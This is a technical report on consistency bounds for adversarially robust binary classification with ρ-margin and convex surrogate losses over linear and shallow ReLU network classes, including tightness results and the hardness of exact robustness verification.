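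The regret of a sign-changing hypothesis has no counterpart in ordinary classification. Without an attacker, the ball shrinks to the point x, and any nonzero score is right for one label and wrong for the other. The conditional risk is therefore η(x) or 1 − η(x), never their sum. An attacker who knows the label can move x to where h is low if the label is positive and to where h is high if it is negative, so h can be wrong for both labels. Without an attacker, only a score of exactly zero could be wrong for both, and Zhong excludes this case by having the ordinary zero-one loss treat a zero score as a prediction of +1.

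The difference matters most when the two labels are equally likely, the case in which convex losses failed above. Every classifier then has zero regret in the ordinary problem, so the bound holds trivially for any surrogate, but in the adversarial problem a classifier whose sign changes within the allowed perturbations still has a regret of 1/2.

### Two error transformations

Ψ must satisfy the assumption for both sign-changing and robustly wrong hypotheses. Robustly right hypotheses add no condition, because Ψ(0) = 0 and the surrogate regret is never negative. Awasthi and colleagues therefore define two functions of the robust regret r, one for sign-changing hypotheses and one for robustly wrong ones.

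The transformation for sign changes, T₁, starts from the fact that the robust regret of a sign-changing h equals t. For r between 1/2 and 1,

T₁(r) is the smallest surrogate regret when the more likely label has probability r, taken over all x and all h that change sign on the ball around x.

The minimum covers only those x at which some other member of H keeps its sign. A sign-changing hypothesis never has a regret below 1/2, so the assumption does not restrict Ψ below 1/2. But the average regret over a distribution can be any number from 0 to 1, and Ψ must be convex on that whole range. For r below 1/2, T₁ is therefore the straight line T₁(r) = 2r·T₁(1/2). No convex function with the same values at 0 and 1/2 can rise above this line between them.

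A robustly wrong h has regret r = 2t − 1, so t = (1 + r)/2. The corresponding transformation is

T₂(r) is the smallest surrogate regret over all x and all h that are robustly wrong at x, when the more likely label has probability (1 + r)/2.

The error transformation is T(r) = min(T₁(r), T₂(r)). By construction, if the robust regret at an input is r, the surrogate regret there is at least T(r). If T is convex and T(0) = 0, it can serve as Ψ. T may not be convex even when T₁ and T₂ are, so convexity has to be checked separately for each loss.

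Without an attacker, the bound requires only the counterpart of T₂. The adversarial problem is harder because its bound also requires T₁, and a loss with a good T₂ can still fail if T₁ is zero.

### The calculation for the ρ-margin loss

Both transformations depend on how large a score a linear function can guarantee on a ball. For h(x) = w·x + b, the lowest score within distance γ of x is w·x + b − γ‖w‖_q. Hölder's inequality gives w·x ≤ ‖w‖_q‖x‖_p, and for any x we can choose the direction of w so that the two sides are equal. With the best direction, the lowest score is

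b + ‖w‖_q(‖x‖_p − γ).

The best bias is b = B. If ‖x‖_p exceeds γ, a larger weight norm helps, and the best choice is ‖w‖_q = W. If ‖x‖_p is less than γ, any weight at all does harm, and the best choice is w = 0. The highest worst-case score that the class can achieve at x is therefore

m(x) = B + W·max(‖x‖_p − γ, 0).

By symmetry, m(x) is also the best worst-case margin for the label −1.

Suppose that h keeps its sign on the ball around x, and let a > 0 be the infimum of |h| over that ball. The supremum-based loss is then 1 − min(a, ρ)/ρ for the label that h predicts and 1 for the other label, whose worst-case margin is negative. If h changes sign on the ball, the loss is 1 for both labels.

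Averaging over the labels gives the conditional surrogate risks. A sign-changing h has risk 1. A robustly right h has risk 1 − t·min(a, ρ)/ρ, and a robustly wrong h has risk 1 − (1 − t)·min(a, ρ)/ρ. The lowest risk in the class comes from a robustly right h with a = m(x). With the abbreviation

s(x) = min(m(x), ρ)/ρ,

which lies between 0 and 1, this lowest risk is 1 − t·s(x). Subtracting it from the other risks gives the surrogate regrets, which the table sets beside the robust ones.

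| Behaviour of h on the ball around x | Robust regret | Surrogate regret |
|---|---|---|
| Changes sign or touches zero | t | t·s(x) |
| Robustly wrong | 2t − 1 | at least (2t − 1)·s(x) |
| Robustly right | 0 | at least 0 |

The entry for robustly wrong hypotheses follows from a ≤ m(x), which makes the regret t·s(x) − (1 − t)·min(a, ρ)/ρ at least t·s(x) − (1 − t)·s(x). The bound is exact when h is wrong with the largest possible margin.

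At every input, then, the surrogate regret is at least s(x) times the robust regret. To obtain a function that works for all inputs, we take the smallest value of s(x). Since m(x) is never below B and equals B when ‖x‖_p ≤ γ, that value is min(B, ρ)/ρ. Hence

T₁(r) = T₂(r) = r·min(B, ρ)/ρ.

The linear extension of T₁ below 1/2 continues the same line. The minimum of the two functions is also this line, so T is convex and T(0) = 0. Setting Ψ = T in the general theorem and dividing by the slope gives the bound stated at the start.

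The two transformations coincide because the ρ-margin loss is capped at 1. A point far on the wrong side of the decision boundary incurs the same loss as one just over it, as with the robust zero-one loss. The surrogate regret is then a constant multiple of the robust regret whenever h attains its largest possible scores.

### The bound with numbers in it

With B = 0.5 and ρ = 1, the factor is 2. If the excess surrogate risk and the surrogate's gap add up to 0.03, the excess robust risk is at most 0.06.

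Multiplying W, B and ρ by the same number leaves the available classifiers and their losses unchanged, so only ratios such as B/ρ can matter. Awasthi and colleagues suggest using the bound to choose the loss once the class is fixed. If B is known, any ρ below B brings the factor down to 1. But a very small ρ makes training harder, because the ρ-margin loss approaches the zero-one loss and fewer training examples fall in the band where the loss has a slope that gradient descent can use.

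Two points are enough to check the inequality in full. Let the inputs be −0.5, labelled +1, and 0.5, labelled −1, with probability 1/2 each. Let γ = 0.1, W = 1, B = 0.5 and ρ = 1. The function −x has a worst-case margin of 0.4 at both points, so its robust risk is 0 and its surrogate risk is 0.6. The function −x + 0.5 has worst-case margins of 0.9 and −0.1, so its losses are 0.1 and 1. Their average, 0.55, is the lowest surrogate risk in the class. The larger margin at the first point lowers the average loss, but the negative margin at the second makes the robust risk 1/2.

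At each point separately, m(x) = 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so the best conditional surrogate risk is 0.1 and the surrogate's gap is 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45. The gap of the robust loss is zero because −x is robustly correct at both points. For −x + 0.5, the left side of the bound is 0.5 and the right side is 2 × (0 + 0.45) = 0.9. The excess surrogate risk is zero, so the inequality holds only because of the surrogate's gap.

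Zhong also states the result in a simpler form. If the surrogate's gap is at most ε, then

R_γ(h) − R_γ(H) ≤ (ρ / min(B, ρ)) · [R_Φ̃(h) − R_Φ̃(H) + ε].

Zhong notes that the case ε = 0 recovers the earlier consistency result of Awasthi and colleagues for the linear class. Unlike that result, the bound also covers distributions with a nonzero gap.

### Why the bias limit sets the constant

The limit W on the weights does not appear in the factor, although larger weights increase the scores, because of inputs near the origin. If ‖x‖_p ≤ γ, the attacker can move x to the origin, where the score is b whatever the weights are, so the worst-case margin at x cannot exceed B. A linear function can be robust at such an input only if its bias outweighs the worst value of w·x that the attacker can produce, and the constant function h = B does this best.

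If B is small compared with ρ, even the best classifier for such an input has a surrogate loss close to 1 on the label it gets right, so being robustly right lowers the surrogate risk only slightly. With B = 0.01 and ρ = 1, a classifier can have a robust regret of 1 and a surrogate regret of only 0.01, so the factor is 100.

Without an attacker, Zhong finds the same slope, min(B, ρ)/ρ, for the ordinary ρ-margin and zero-one losses. In that problem, the scores are limited to B only at the origin. The attacker extends this limit to the whole ball of radius γ, so more of the data may fall where the slope is lowest, but the lowest slope is unchanged.

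Data away from the origin allow a smaller factor. Suppose that ‖x‖_p ≥ γ + δ for almost every input. Then m(x) ≥ B + Wδ, and the version of the theorem for a single distribution gives the factor

ρ / min(B + Wδ, ρ).

Both points in the last example are 0.4 outside the ball, so the factor falls from 2 to 1/0.9. The right side of the bound becomes 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, which equals the excess robust risk of −x + 0.5. The general bound was loose in that example only because it allowed for inputs near the origin, which the distribution did not contain.

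### A class with no bias

When B = 0, the factor ρ/min(B, ρ) is infinite, so the bound for all distributions is vacuous. Inputs whose perturbation ball contains the origin do not cause this, because both regrets are zero there. A linear function without a bias is zero at the origin, so no hypothesis can keep its sign on such a ball, and every hypothesis has robust and surrogate conditional risks of 1 at these inputs.

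No single positive slope works for all inputs just outside the ball, where m(x) = W(‖x‖_p − γ) is positive but can be arbitrarily small. Some hypothesis is robustly correct at each such input, so others can have a large robust regret there, while their surrogate regret may be close to zero.

If the data stay at least δ outside the ball, the factor is finite again:

ρ / min(Wδ, ρ).

With W = 2, δ = 0.2 and ρ = 1, the factor is 2.5. The weight limit now plays the role of the bias limit, and a larger W or a smaller ρ can bring the factor down to 1. The data only have to avoid the shell between γ and γ + δ. They may lie inside the ball, since inputs there add nothing to either side.

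A weaker guarantee survives when the data come right up to the ball, provided that few of them lie close to it. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* replaces the fixed constant with one that may vary with the input and the hypothesis, and then averages it. In the linear class with B = 0, the robust regret at x is at most the surrogate regret divided by s(x). Since the robust regret is at most 1, its square obeys the same limit. The square-root case of the enhanced bound then gives

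R_γ(h) − R_γ(H) + M_γ(H) ≤ √(E_x[1/s(x)]) · √(R_Φ̃(h) − R_Φ̃(H) + M_Φ̃(H)),

where inputs inside the ball count as zero in the average of 1/s(x).

For instance, let W = ρ = 1 and γ = 0.1, and suppose the input norm has a density on [0.1, 1] proportional to its distance from 0.1. Then E_x[1/s(x)] is about 2.2, and the constant in front of the square root is about 1.5. If the sum on the right is 0.01, the excess robust risk is at most about 0.15. Under a uniform density on the same range, E_x[1/s(x)] is infinite and the square-root bound fails too. When the distribution is close to the attacker's ball, we can therefore lose both the linear rate and the finite constant in the square-root bound.

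### Tightness

Could a cleverer proof replace the factor by a smaller one? Awasthi and colleagues show that it could not, if the bound is to hold for every distribution. Their tightness theorem says that if T is convex, T(0) = 0 and T₂ ≤ T₁, then for any r between 0 and 1 and any δ > 0 there are a distribution and a hypothesis h for which

R_γ(h) − R_γ(H) + M_γ(H) = r

and the sum R_Φ̃(h) − R_Φ̃(H) + M_Φ̃(H) lies between T(r) and T(r) + δ. Any function larger than T at some r would therefore violate the inequality for one of these distributions.

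The proof uses a distribution with a single input, x₀, and label probability η(x₀) = (1 + r)/2. The risk therefore equals the conditional risk at x₀, so both gaps are zero and the excess risks equal the regrets at x₀. The proof chooses an h that is robustly wrong at x₀ and has a surrogate regret within δ of the minimum. The robust regret of this h is 2η(x₀) − 1 = r.

The condition T₂ ≤ T₁ ensures that robustly wrong hypotheses determine the minimum. If sign-changing hypotheses determined it instead, this construction would not cover regrets below 1/2, because a sign-changing hypothesis always has regret at least 1/2 at a single input. For the ρ-margin loss, T₂ = T₁.

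For the linear class, s(x) takes its lowest value when x is within γ of the origin, so this example places x₀ at the origin, with B = 0.5, ρ = 1 and η(x₀) = 0.8. The constant function 0.5 is the best for both losses, with a robust risk of 0.2 and a surrogate risk of 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The constant function −0.5 has a robust risk of 0.8 and a surrogate risk of 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Its excess robust risk is 0.6 and its excess surrogate risk is 0.3, so the factor of 2 is exact. The zero function, which fails for both labels, has an excess robust risk of 0.8 and an excess surrogate risk of 0.4, again a factor of 2.

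Tightness in this sense concerns the worst distribution. If x₀ were at distance 1 from the origin, with W = 1 and γ = 0.1, then m(x₀) would be 1.4 and the factor for that distribution would be 1. The theorem shows that no better function of the same quantities works for every distribution. It does not imply that the bound is close for a given data set, as the two-point example showed.

### When the bias limit reaches ρ

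If B ≥ ρ, the factor is 1 and the bound becomes much simpler. Every input then has m(x) ≥ ρ and s(x) = 1, so the lowest conditional surrogate risk is 1 − t. The lowest conditional robust risk is also 1 − t. Excess risk plus gap is the risk minus the average of these minima, so the same number comes off both sides, and what remains is

R_γ(h) ≤ R_Φ̃(h).

This is the plain upper bound from the start of the report, which needs no theory of consistency. Awasthi and colleagues call such situations "trivial cases", but they still consider the bounds worth studying because the tightness theorem shows that no other function of the surrogate's excess risk and gap gives a stronger guarantee for all distributions.

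The argument is sound, but it shows that the inequality is optimal, not that it is new. When B ≥ ρ, the theorem gives no guarantee for a particular classifier beyond what its surrogate risk already gives. Zhong's simulation of the adversarial bound also has B ≥ ρ. With probability 7/8, the label is −1 and the input lies in a cluster just below γ = 0.1. The remaining inputs are at 1, labelled −1, and at −1, labelled +1, with probability 1/16 each. The classifier is −5x, and ρ = 1. The attacker can push every input in the cluster below zero, where the classifier predicts +1, so each of these examples has a loss of 1 under both the robust zero-one loss and the surrogate. The two isolated points have a loss of 0 under both. Both risks are therefore 7/8, but the simulation does not test the factor ρ/B.

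When B < ρ, the H-consistency bound can be tighter than the plain inequality. In the single-input example, the constant function 0.5 has a surrogate risk of 0.6, so the plain inequality limits its robust risk to 0.6. The H-consistency bound gives the exact value, 0.2, because it accounts for the fact that no classifier in the class can have a surrogate risk below 0.6. The H-consistency bound can also be looser, as it is for −x + 0.5 in the two-point example. The true robust risk there is 0.5, the plain inequality gives 0.55, and the H-consistency bound with factor 2 gives 0.9.

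The same one-to-one relation holds when H contains all measurable functions. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) proves that the excess robust risk is then at most the excess supremum-based ρ-margin risk. The proof shows that the two risks have the same lowest value, so subtracting it from both sides of R_γ(h) ≤ R_Φ̃(h) gives this bound with no gap terms.

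In a linear class, the lowest surrogate and robust risks may differ even when B ≥ ρ. Raising B to 1 in the two-point example reduces the factor to 1, but the lowest surrogate risk in the class is 0.5, while the lowest robust risk is still 0. The constant function 1 attains that surrogate minimum but misclassifies one of the two points.

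## The bound for networks with one hidden layer

The calculation for linear functions used two properties of the class. It contains −h whenever it contains h, and at every input x some member can guarantee a worst-case score of m(x), which never falls below B. Networks with one hidden layer share the first property, because reversing the signs of the output weights u_j reverses the score. The regrets at each input therefore keep the same form, with a new m(x). For the supremum-based ρ-margin loss, every network h in the class satisfies

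R_γ(h) − R_γ(H) + M_γ(H) ≤ (ρ / min(m*, ρ)) · [R_Φ̃(h) − R_Φ̃(H) + M_Φ̃(H)],

where m* is the lowest value of m(x) on the unit ball:

m* = inf over x of [sup over h in H of (inf of h(x') over ‖x' − x‖ ≤ γ)].

Zhong first states the bound with this constant and then relaxes it by putting ΛB in place of m*.

The innermost infimum is hard to compute for a network. With a linear function, the attacker can always lower the score by γ‖w‖_q. In a network, a perturbation switches some hidden units on and others off, and units with output weights of opposite sign push the score in opposite directions, so there is no general formula for the worst-case score of a given network. But m* depends only on the best network at each input, and that network is simple.

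### Setting the hidden weights to zero

Zhong's lower bound on m* takes three steps. First, choosing a separate network for each input is at least as good as choosing one network for all of them, so m* is at least the highest score that a single network can guarantee on every ball at once. Second, set every hidden weight vector w_j to zero. Each unit then outputs (b)_+ whatever the input, and the attacker has no effect. Third, take b = B and give each of the n units the output weight Λ/n. The absolute output weights sum to Λ, as the class allows, and the score is

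n · (Λ/n) · B = ΛB.

Hence m* ≥ ΛB, and the factor in the bound is at most ρ / min(ΛB, ρ).

At a related step in the thesis, Zhong only needs some network with a positive score on the whole ball, and gives every unit the output weight 1/Λ. The weights of n units then sum to n/Λ, which exceeds the limit of Λ when n is greater than Λ². For Λ = 4, a network with 17 or more units is therefore outside the class. Weights of Λ/n keep the network in the class, and the conclusion still holds.

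The relaxation from m* to ΛB loses nothing on the unit ball. If x lies within γ of the origin, the attacker can move it to the origin, where no network in the class scores above ΛB. So m* equals ΛB exactly. Further out, we can give all the units the same weight vector, of norm W and pointing towards x. With b = B they are all active on the whole ball around x, the network is linear there, and its lowest score is

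m(x) = Λ · [B + W·max(‖x‖_p − γ, 0)].

Zhong shows that the right-hand side is an upper limit, and this choice of weights attains it. The best robust score is therefore Λ times that of the linear class with the same W and B.

### What the hidden units contribute

With Λ = 4, B = 0.5 and ρ = 1, ΛB is 2 and the factor is 1, while the linear class with the same B has a factor of 2. The improvement comes entirely from the larger scores, since a linear class with limits ΛW and ΛB would have the same m(x) and the same factor as the network class. The width n does not matter either, because one unit with output weight 4 produces the same constant score of 2 as a hundred units with output weight 0.04. Since ΛB exceeds ρ here, the bound reduces to R_γ(h) ≤ R_Φ̃(h), as it did for linear functions with B ≥ ρ.

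Hidden units make a difference to the other terms of the bound. Let the inputs be −0.5, 0 and 0.5, labelled +1, −1 and +1, with probability 1/3 each, and let γ = 0.1, W = 1, B = 0.5 and Λ = 4. A linear function that is positive at both outer points is also positive at 0, so the lowest robust risk in the linear class is 1/3. The three-unit network

h(x) = 0.7(x + 0.1)_+ + 0.7(−x + 0.1)_+ − 2.5(0·x + 0.1)_+

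has a robust risk of 0. Its score is −0.11 everywhere within 0.1 of the origin and at least 0.10 within 0.1 of either outer point.

With ρ = 1, however, this network does not minimise the surrogate risk over the class. Its surrogate risk is about 0.90, while that of the constant function 1 is 1/3. No network in the class has a lower surrogate risk. A network that is not robustly correct at one of the three points has a surrogate loss of 1 there, so its surrogate risk is at least 1/3. A network that is robustly correct at all three has a surrogate risk of at least 0.46, because h(0.4) + h(−0.4) − 2h(0) cannot exceed 0.4ΛW = 1.6. The constant function therefore minimises the surrogate risk, but its robust risk is 1/3 above the best in the class. This is consistent with the bound because the surrogate's minimizability gap is also 1/3.

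Lowering ρ to 0.1 reduces the three-unit network's surrogate risk to 0. The gap therefore vanishes, and any network with a small surrogate risk must have a small robust risk. The factor is 1 in both cases because constant functions alone determine it.

### Networks without a bias, and deeper ones

In their 2021 study of calibration, Awasthi and colleagues used networks without a bias, h(x) = u_1(w_1·x)_+ + … + u_n(w_n·x)_+. Like linear functions without a bias, these networks all give a score of zero at the origin, so they allowed only inputs with γ < ‖x‖ ≤ 1 in the Euclidean norm. Setting the hidden weights to zero would give the zero function, so they instead set w_j = Wx and u_j = Λ/n, which guarantees a score of at least ΛW‖x‖(‖x‖ − γ). Using weight vectors of the maximum length W raises this to ΛW(‖x‖ − γ), the formula for m(x) with B = 0.

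As in the linear class, this score approaches zero at the edge of the excluded ball, so m* is zero and no finite factor works for all distributions. The early version of the study avoided this because it left Λ unlimited, so some network scores above ρ throughout the ball around any admitted input. A finite Λ is enough if the data stay at least a distance δ outside the excluded ball. The factor is then ρ / min(ΛWδ, ρ), which is 2.5 for Λ = 4, W = 1, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 1.

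The argument extends to deeper networks if the units have biases. If the units of the last hidden layer have biases of up to B and their output weights can sum to Λ in absolute value, setting all weights into that layer to zero again produces the constant score ΛB. The factor is therefore at most ρ / min(ΛB, ρ) at any depth. It may be smaller, because later layers can amplify the biases of earlier ones. Zhong remarks that the proofs for ordinary classification could be adapted to multi-layer networks. However, an extension that relies on constant functions gives little information about the effect of depth, just as the original bound gives little about the effect of width.

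Recent work has mostly extended the theory in other directions. Zhong's thesis generalises multiclass bounds to classes with bounded scores, whereas earlier proofs assumed that the scores at an input could take any real value. In 2026 Mohri and Zhong studied smooth losses for classification and structured prediction. Frank leaves open whether the adversarial bounds for all measurable functions could sharpen those for a restricted class.

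### Computing the worst case

The bound concerns the exact supremum-based loss, so applying it to a network requires the lowest margin within the attacker's reach of every example. For a single hidden layer, this is already a hard combinatorial problem. A construction that Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, describes makes the reason visible. Take a graph, assign an input coordinate to each vertex, and give the network two hidden units for each edge {i, j}:

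(x_i − x_j)_+ + (x_j − x_i)_+ = |x_i − x_j|.

Let every output weight be 1, and let the attacker start at the origin and change each coordinate by up to γ. The score is convex in each coordinate, so moving a coordinate to one of its limits, γ or −γ, never lowers the score. The attacker can therefore reach the highest score by setting every coordinate to γ or −γ, which divides the vertices into two groups. Only edges between the groups add to the score, and each adds 2γ, so the highest score is 2γ times the largest number of edges that any division can cut. A triangle allows two cut edges, so its highest score is 0.4 when γ = 0.1. Finding the largest cut is NP-hard for general graphs.

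This network belongs to the class studied here, up to a rescaling of its weights. Adding a small shared bias and one more unit, with zero hidden weights and a negative output weight, makes the network robustly negative exactly when the largest cut is below a chosen size. So even the robust zero-one loss at a single input is hard to compute.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verifying a network with one hidden layer and one output is coNP-hard over any set of inputs that contains an open set, so the hardness does not come from the shape of the attacker's region. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating the maximum of such a network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

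The problem is manageable in low dimensions. The n hidden units divide a d-dimensional input space into at most about n^d regions, the network is linear on each, and an algorithm can go through them one by one. A hundred units with two inputs give at most 5,051 regions, but the enumeration is impractical for an image with hundreds of pixels. Froese, Grillo and colleagues proved that, under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logical satisfiability, no algorithm can do essentially better than a running time that grows like n to a power proportional to d.

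These are worst-case results, but the hard networks do not depend on exact coincidences among their weights. Soltanalian encoded logical formulas with m clauses in networks with four ReLU units per clause and added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ to every weight and bias. The encoding separates satisfiable formulas from badly unsatisfiable ones by an amount proportional to m, and with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8) the noise does not change the answer. So under the standard assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems efficiently, no exact verifier can run in expected polynomial time on every network perturbed in this way. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

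### Replacing the worst case by an attack or a certificate

In practice, training replaces the exact inner maximum with something cheaper. An attack searches for a damaging x' and uses the worst one it finds. A certified relaxation computes a score that the margin provably cannot fall below. Write R_att(h) and R_cert(h) for the ρ-margin risks that result. An attack can miss the worst point and a certificate can be too pessimistic, so

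R_att(h) ≤ R_Φ̃(h) ≤ R_cert(h).

The H-consistency bound needs an upper limit on R_Φ̃(h) − R_Φ̃(H). For the certificate, adding and subtracting R_cert(H), the lowest certified risk in the class, gives

R_Φ̃(h) − R_Φ̃(H) ≤ [R_cert(h) − R_cert(H)] + [R_cert(H) − R_Φ̃(H)].

Training can shrink the first bracket. The second comes from the relaxation. It is small whenever the certificate is nearly exact on at least one network that is nearly optimal for the true surrogate, even if the certificate is loose on other networks, including the trained one.

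For the attack, let Δ(h) = R_Φ̃(h) − R_att(h) be the average loss that the attack misses. Since R_att(H) is at most R_Φ̃(H),

R_Φ̃(h) − R_Φ̃(H) ≤ [R_att(h) − R_att(H)] + Δ(h).

Here the bound depends on the attack's error at the trained network, Δ(h). This is the less favourable case, because training on R_att favours networks on which the attack fails. The factor ρ / min(ΛB, ρ) multiplies the extra term in both inequalities. Because the ρ-margin loss lies between 0 and 1, an attack that is exact on 95 per cent of examples has Δ(h) ≤ 0.05, which adds at most 0.05 to the bound when the factor is 1 and 0.10 when it is 2. Nobody can tell on how many examples the attack was exact without solving the hard problem, or at least certifying the network.

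For the three-unit network above, interval bound propagation, a standard relaxation, gives a misleading certificate. It finds the range of each hidden unit separately and then combines the worst endpoints. Around the origin, (x + 0.1)_+ and (−x + 0.1)_+ both range from 0 to 0.2, so the method's upper bound on the score is 0.7 · 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.03. The true maximum is −0.11, because the two units cannot both equal 0.2 at the same x'. With ρ = 0.1, the certified risk of this perfectly robust network is therefore 1/3, no better than that of the constant function 1.

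Changing the output weights to 0.6, 0.6 and −2.7 fixes this. Interval bounds then certify a margin of 0.03 at all three points, and with ρ = 0.03 the certified risk is 0. The relaxation no longer increases the risk, even though the certified margin at the origin is still far below the true margin of 0.15.

For perturbations measured in the ℓ_1 norm, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always certify a radius within a factor of about ln n of the true radius for networks with n neurons. The networks in this result may have any number of layers.

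An attack can also fail in a simple case. Let h(x) = (4x + 0.1)_+ − (0·x + 0.1)_+, with W = 4, and take the input −0.05 with label −1 and γ = 0.1. The first unit is inactive at −0.05, so the score there is −0.1 and its gradient is zero. A gradient-based attack that starts at this input doesn't move and, with ρ = 0.1, computes a loss of 0. At x' = 0.05 the score is 0.2, so the true loss is 1. In one dimension, starting from several random points would probably find the error, but the hardness results rule out an efficient attack that always succeeds.

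An attack gives a lower bound on the robust risk, since every example it breaks counts towards that risk. If it breaks 20 per cent of examples and the certified risk is 0.35, the robust risk lies between 0.20 and 0.35.

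## Why hinge, logistic and sigmoid losses get no bound, and what a noise condition restores

The bounds so far are all for the ρ-margin loss. In practice, adversarial training mostly minimises a supremum-based loss with a convex Φ, as Awasthi and colleagues note. Zhong proves that no useful H-consistency bound for such a loss can cover every distribution. The same holds for the sigmoid loss, which is not convex.

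### The negative theorem

The theorem makes the same assumptions about the class H as the calibration theorem of Awasthi and colleagues: H contains the zero function, and for some input x₀, one function in H is positive throughout the ball of radius γ around x₀ and another is negative throughout that ball.

The margin loss Φ is non-increasing and either convex or symmetric. Symmetric means that Φ(t) + Φ(−t) equals a constant C for every t. The hinge and logistic losses are convex. The sigmoid loss is symmetric with C = 2, and the ramp loss, without the shift that Bao and colleagues added, is symmetric with C = 1. The ρ-margin loss is neither convex nor symmetric.

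Now suppose that some non-decreasing function f satisfies

R_γ(h) − R_γ(H) ≤ f(R_Φ̃(h) − R_Φ̃(H))

for every h in H and every distribution. Then f(t) ≥ 1/2 for every t ≥ 0. Such an inequality permits an excess robust risk of 1/2 even for a hypothesis that minimises the surrogate exactly.

### The proof

Suppose the distribution puts all its probability on one input x₀, and both labels are equally likely there, so η(x₀) = 1/2. Let m and M be the lowest and highest values of h on the ball around x₀.

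The function in H that is positive on the whole ball attains the lowest robust risk in H, which is 1/2. The zero function fails for both labels, so its robust risk is 1 and its excess robust risk is 1/2.

It remains to show that the zero function minimises the surrogate risk. The worst-case margin is m for the label +1 and −M for the label −1, which gives

R_Φ̃(h) = ½Φ(m) + ½Φ(−M).

If Φ is convex, the inequality from the calibration theorem implies that this average is at least Φ(0), the surrogate risk of the zero function.

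If Φ is symmetric, we need a different argument. From m ≤ M we get Φ(m) ≥ Φ(M), and therefore

½Φ(m) + ½Φ(−M) ≥ ½Φ(M) + ½Φ(−M) = C/2.

Setting t = 0 in the definition of symmetry gives 2Φ(0) = C, so the lower limit C/2 is again Φ(0). The zero function attains this limit.

In both cases the zero function has an excess surrogate risk of 0 and an excess robust risk of 1/2, so f(0) ≥ 1/2. Because f never decreases, f(t) ≥ 1/2 for every t.

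Zhong adds the symmetric losses and the figure of 1/2 to the earlier calibration results of Bao et al. and Awasthi et al.

Adding minimizability gaps to the inequality does not help, because both gaps are zero when there is only one input. A bound using Γ would require Γ(0) ≥ 1/2, but Γ(0) is supposed to be 0.

### Does the result depend on how we count ties?

The proof uses the zero function and relies on the convention that the robust zero-one loss counts a score of zero as an error for both labels. If a score of zero counted as a prediction of +1, the zero function would be right whenever the label is +1. Its robust risk would be 1/2, and this counterexample would disappear.

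A sloping function brings it back. Let x₀ = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, and consider

h(x) = c(x − 0.3), with c > 0.

Between 0.2 and 0.4 the score runs from −0.1c to 0.1c. The attacker can make the score's sign strictly wrong for either label, so the robust risk is 1 however ties are counted. The worst-case margin is −0.1c for both labels, so the surrogate risk is Φ(−0.1c), which approaches Φ(0) as the slope c approaches 0.

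The table gives the excess surrogate risk in the linear class for W = 1 and B = 0.5, with k = 1 for the sigmoid loss and ρ = 1 for the ρ-margin loss. The excess robust risk is 1/2 in every row.

| Slope c | Hinge | Logistic | Sigmoid | ρ-margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.074 | 0.100 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.001 | 0.35 |

For any t > 0, a small enough c makes the excess surrogate risk less than t, so f(t) ≥ 1/2 however we count ties. This argument does not constrain f(0), but training never reaches the exact minimum. Flattening the line does not lower the ρ-margin loss, because that loss is already at its maximum for both labels.

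The same argument works for shallow neural networks. If a network changes sign on the ball, multiplying its output weights by a positive number below 1 keeps it in the class and doesn't change its signs, and its surrogate risk tends to Φ(0) as that number goes to 0.

### How much survives for every distribution

Zhong concludes that commonly used losses "cannot benefit from any useful" bound. That is correct for guarantees over all distributions, but the proof requires an input whose two labels are equally likely. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) points out that, over all measurable functions, a loss that is inconsistent in general may still be consistent for particular distributions. We can calculate the error transformation to see which distributions prevent a useful bound in a restricted hypothesis class.

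For the linear class with B > 0, let t again be the probability of the more likely label at x. Let κ = min(B, 1) for the hinge loss and κ = tanh(kB) for the sigmoid loss. Both losses equal 1 at a margin of zero.

If h changes sign on the ball or touches zero, its worst-case margin is at most zero for both labels, so its conditional surrogate risk is at least 1. If h is robustly wrong, its loss exceeds 1 by some amount on the more likely label and is below 1 by at most that amount on the less likely label, so its conditional surrogate risk is also at least 1.

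A constant function can do better. Let it predict the more likely label, with a score of size min(B, 1) for the hinge loss or B for the sigmoid loss. The attacker cannot alter a constant, so its conditional risk is

t(1 − κ) + (1 − t)(1 + κ) = 1 − (2t − 1)κ.

Any h that is not robustly correct therefore has a surrogate regret of at least (2t − 1)κ. At inputs within γ of the origin, no linear function in the class has a lower surrogate regret than the constant function, and the zero function's regret is exactly (2t − 1)κ.

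| Behaviour of h on the ball around x | Robust regret | Smallest surrogate regret |
|---|---|---|
| Changes sign or touches zero | t | (2t − 1)κ |
| Robustly wrong | 2t − 1 | (2t − 1)κ |

At t = 1/2, a sign-changing hypothesis has a robust regret r of 1/2 but may have no surrogate regret. The transformation for sign changes is T₁(r) = (2r − 1)κ for r ≥ 1/2, and its linear extension below 1/2 is zero. The transformation for robustly wrong hypotheses, T₂(r) = rκ, is never smaller than T₁. The error transformation T is therefore T₁, which is zero from r = 0 to 1/2 and then rises linearly to κ at r = 1.

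T is still convex with T(0) = 0, so the general theorem applies. For every distribution it gives

R_γ(h) − R_γ(H) + M_γ(H) ≤ 1/2 + (1/(2κ)) · [R_Φ̃(h) − R_Φ̃(H) + M_Φ̃(H)].

The right-hand side starts at 1/2, exactly the value the negative theorem requires. The hinge and sigmoid losses therefore do have a bound, but it guarantees little, because a classifier with no surrogate regret anywhere may still have an average robust regret of 1/2.

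Label probabilities close to 1/2 are almost as harmful as a probability of exactly 1/2. At t = 0.51, a sign-changing hypothesis has a robust regret of 0.51 and may have a surrogate regret of 0.02κ.

### The factor under Massart's condition

Under Massart's noise condition, t is at least 1/2 + β at almost every input. This removes the interval of label probabilities around 1/2 in which the surrogate regret can be arbitrarily small.

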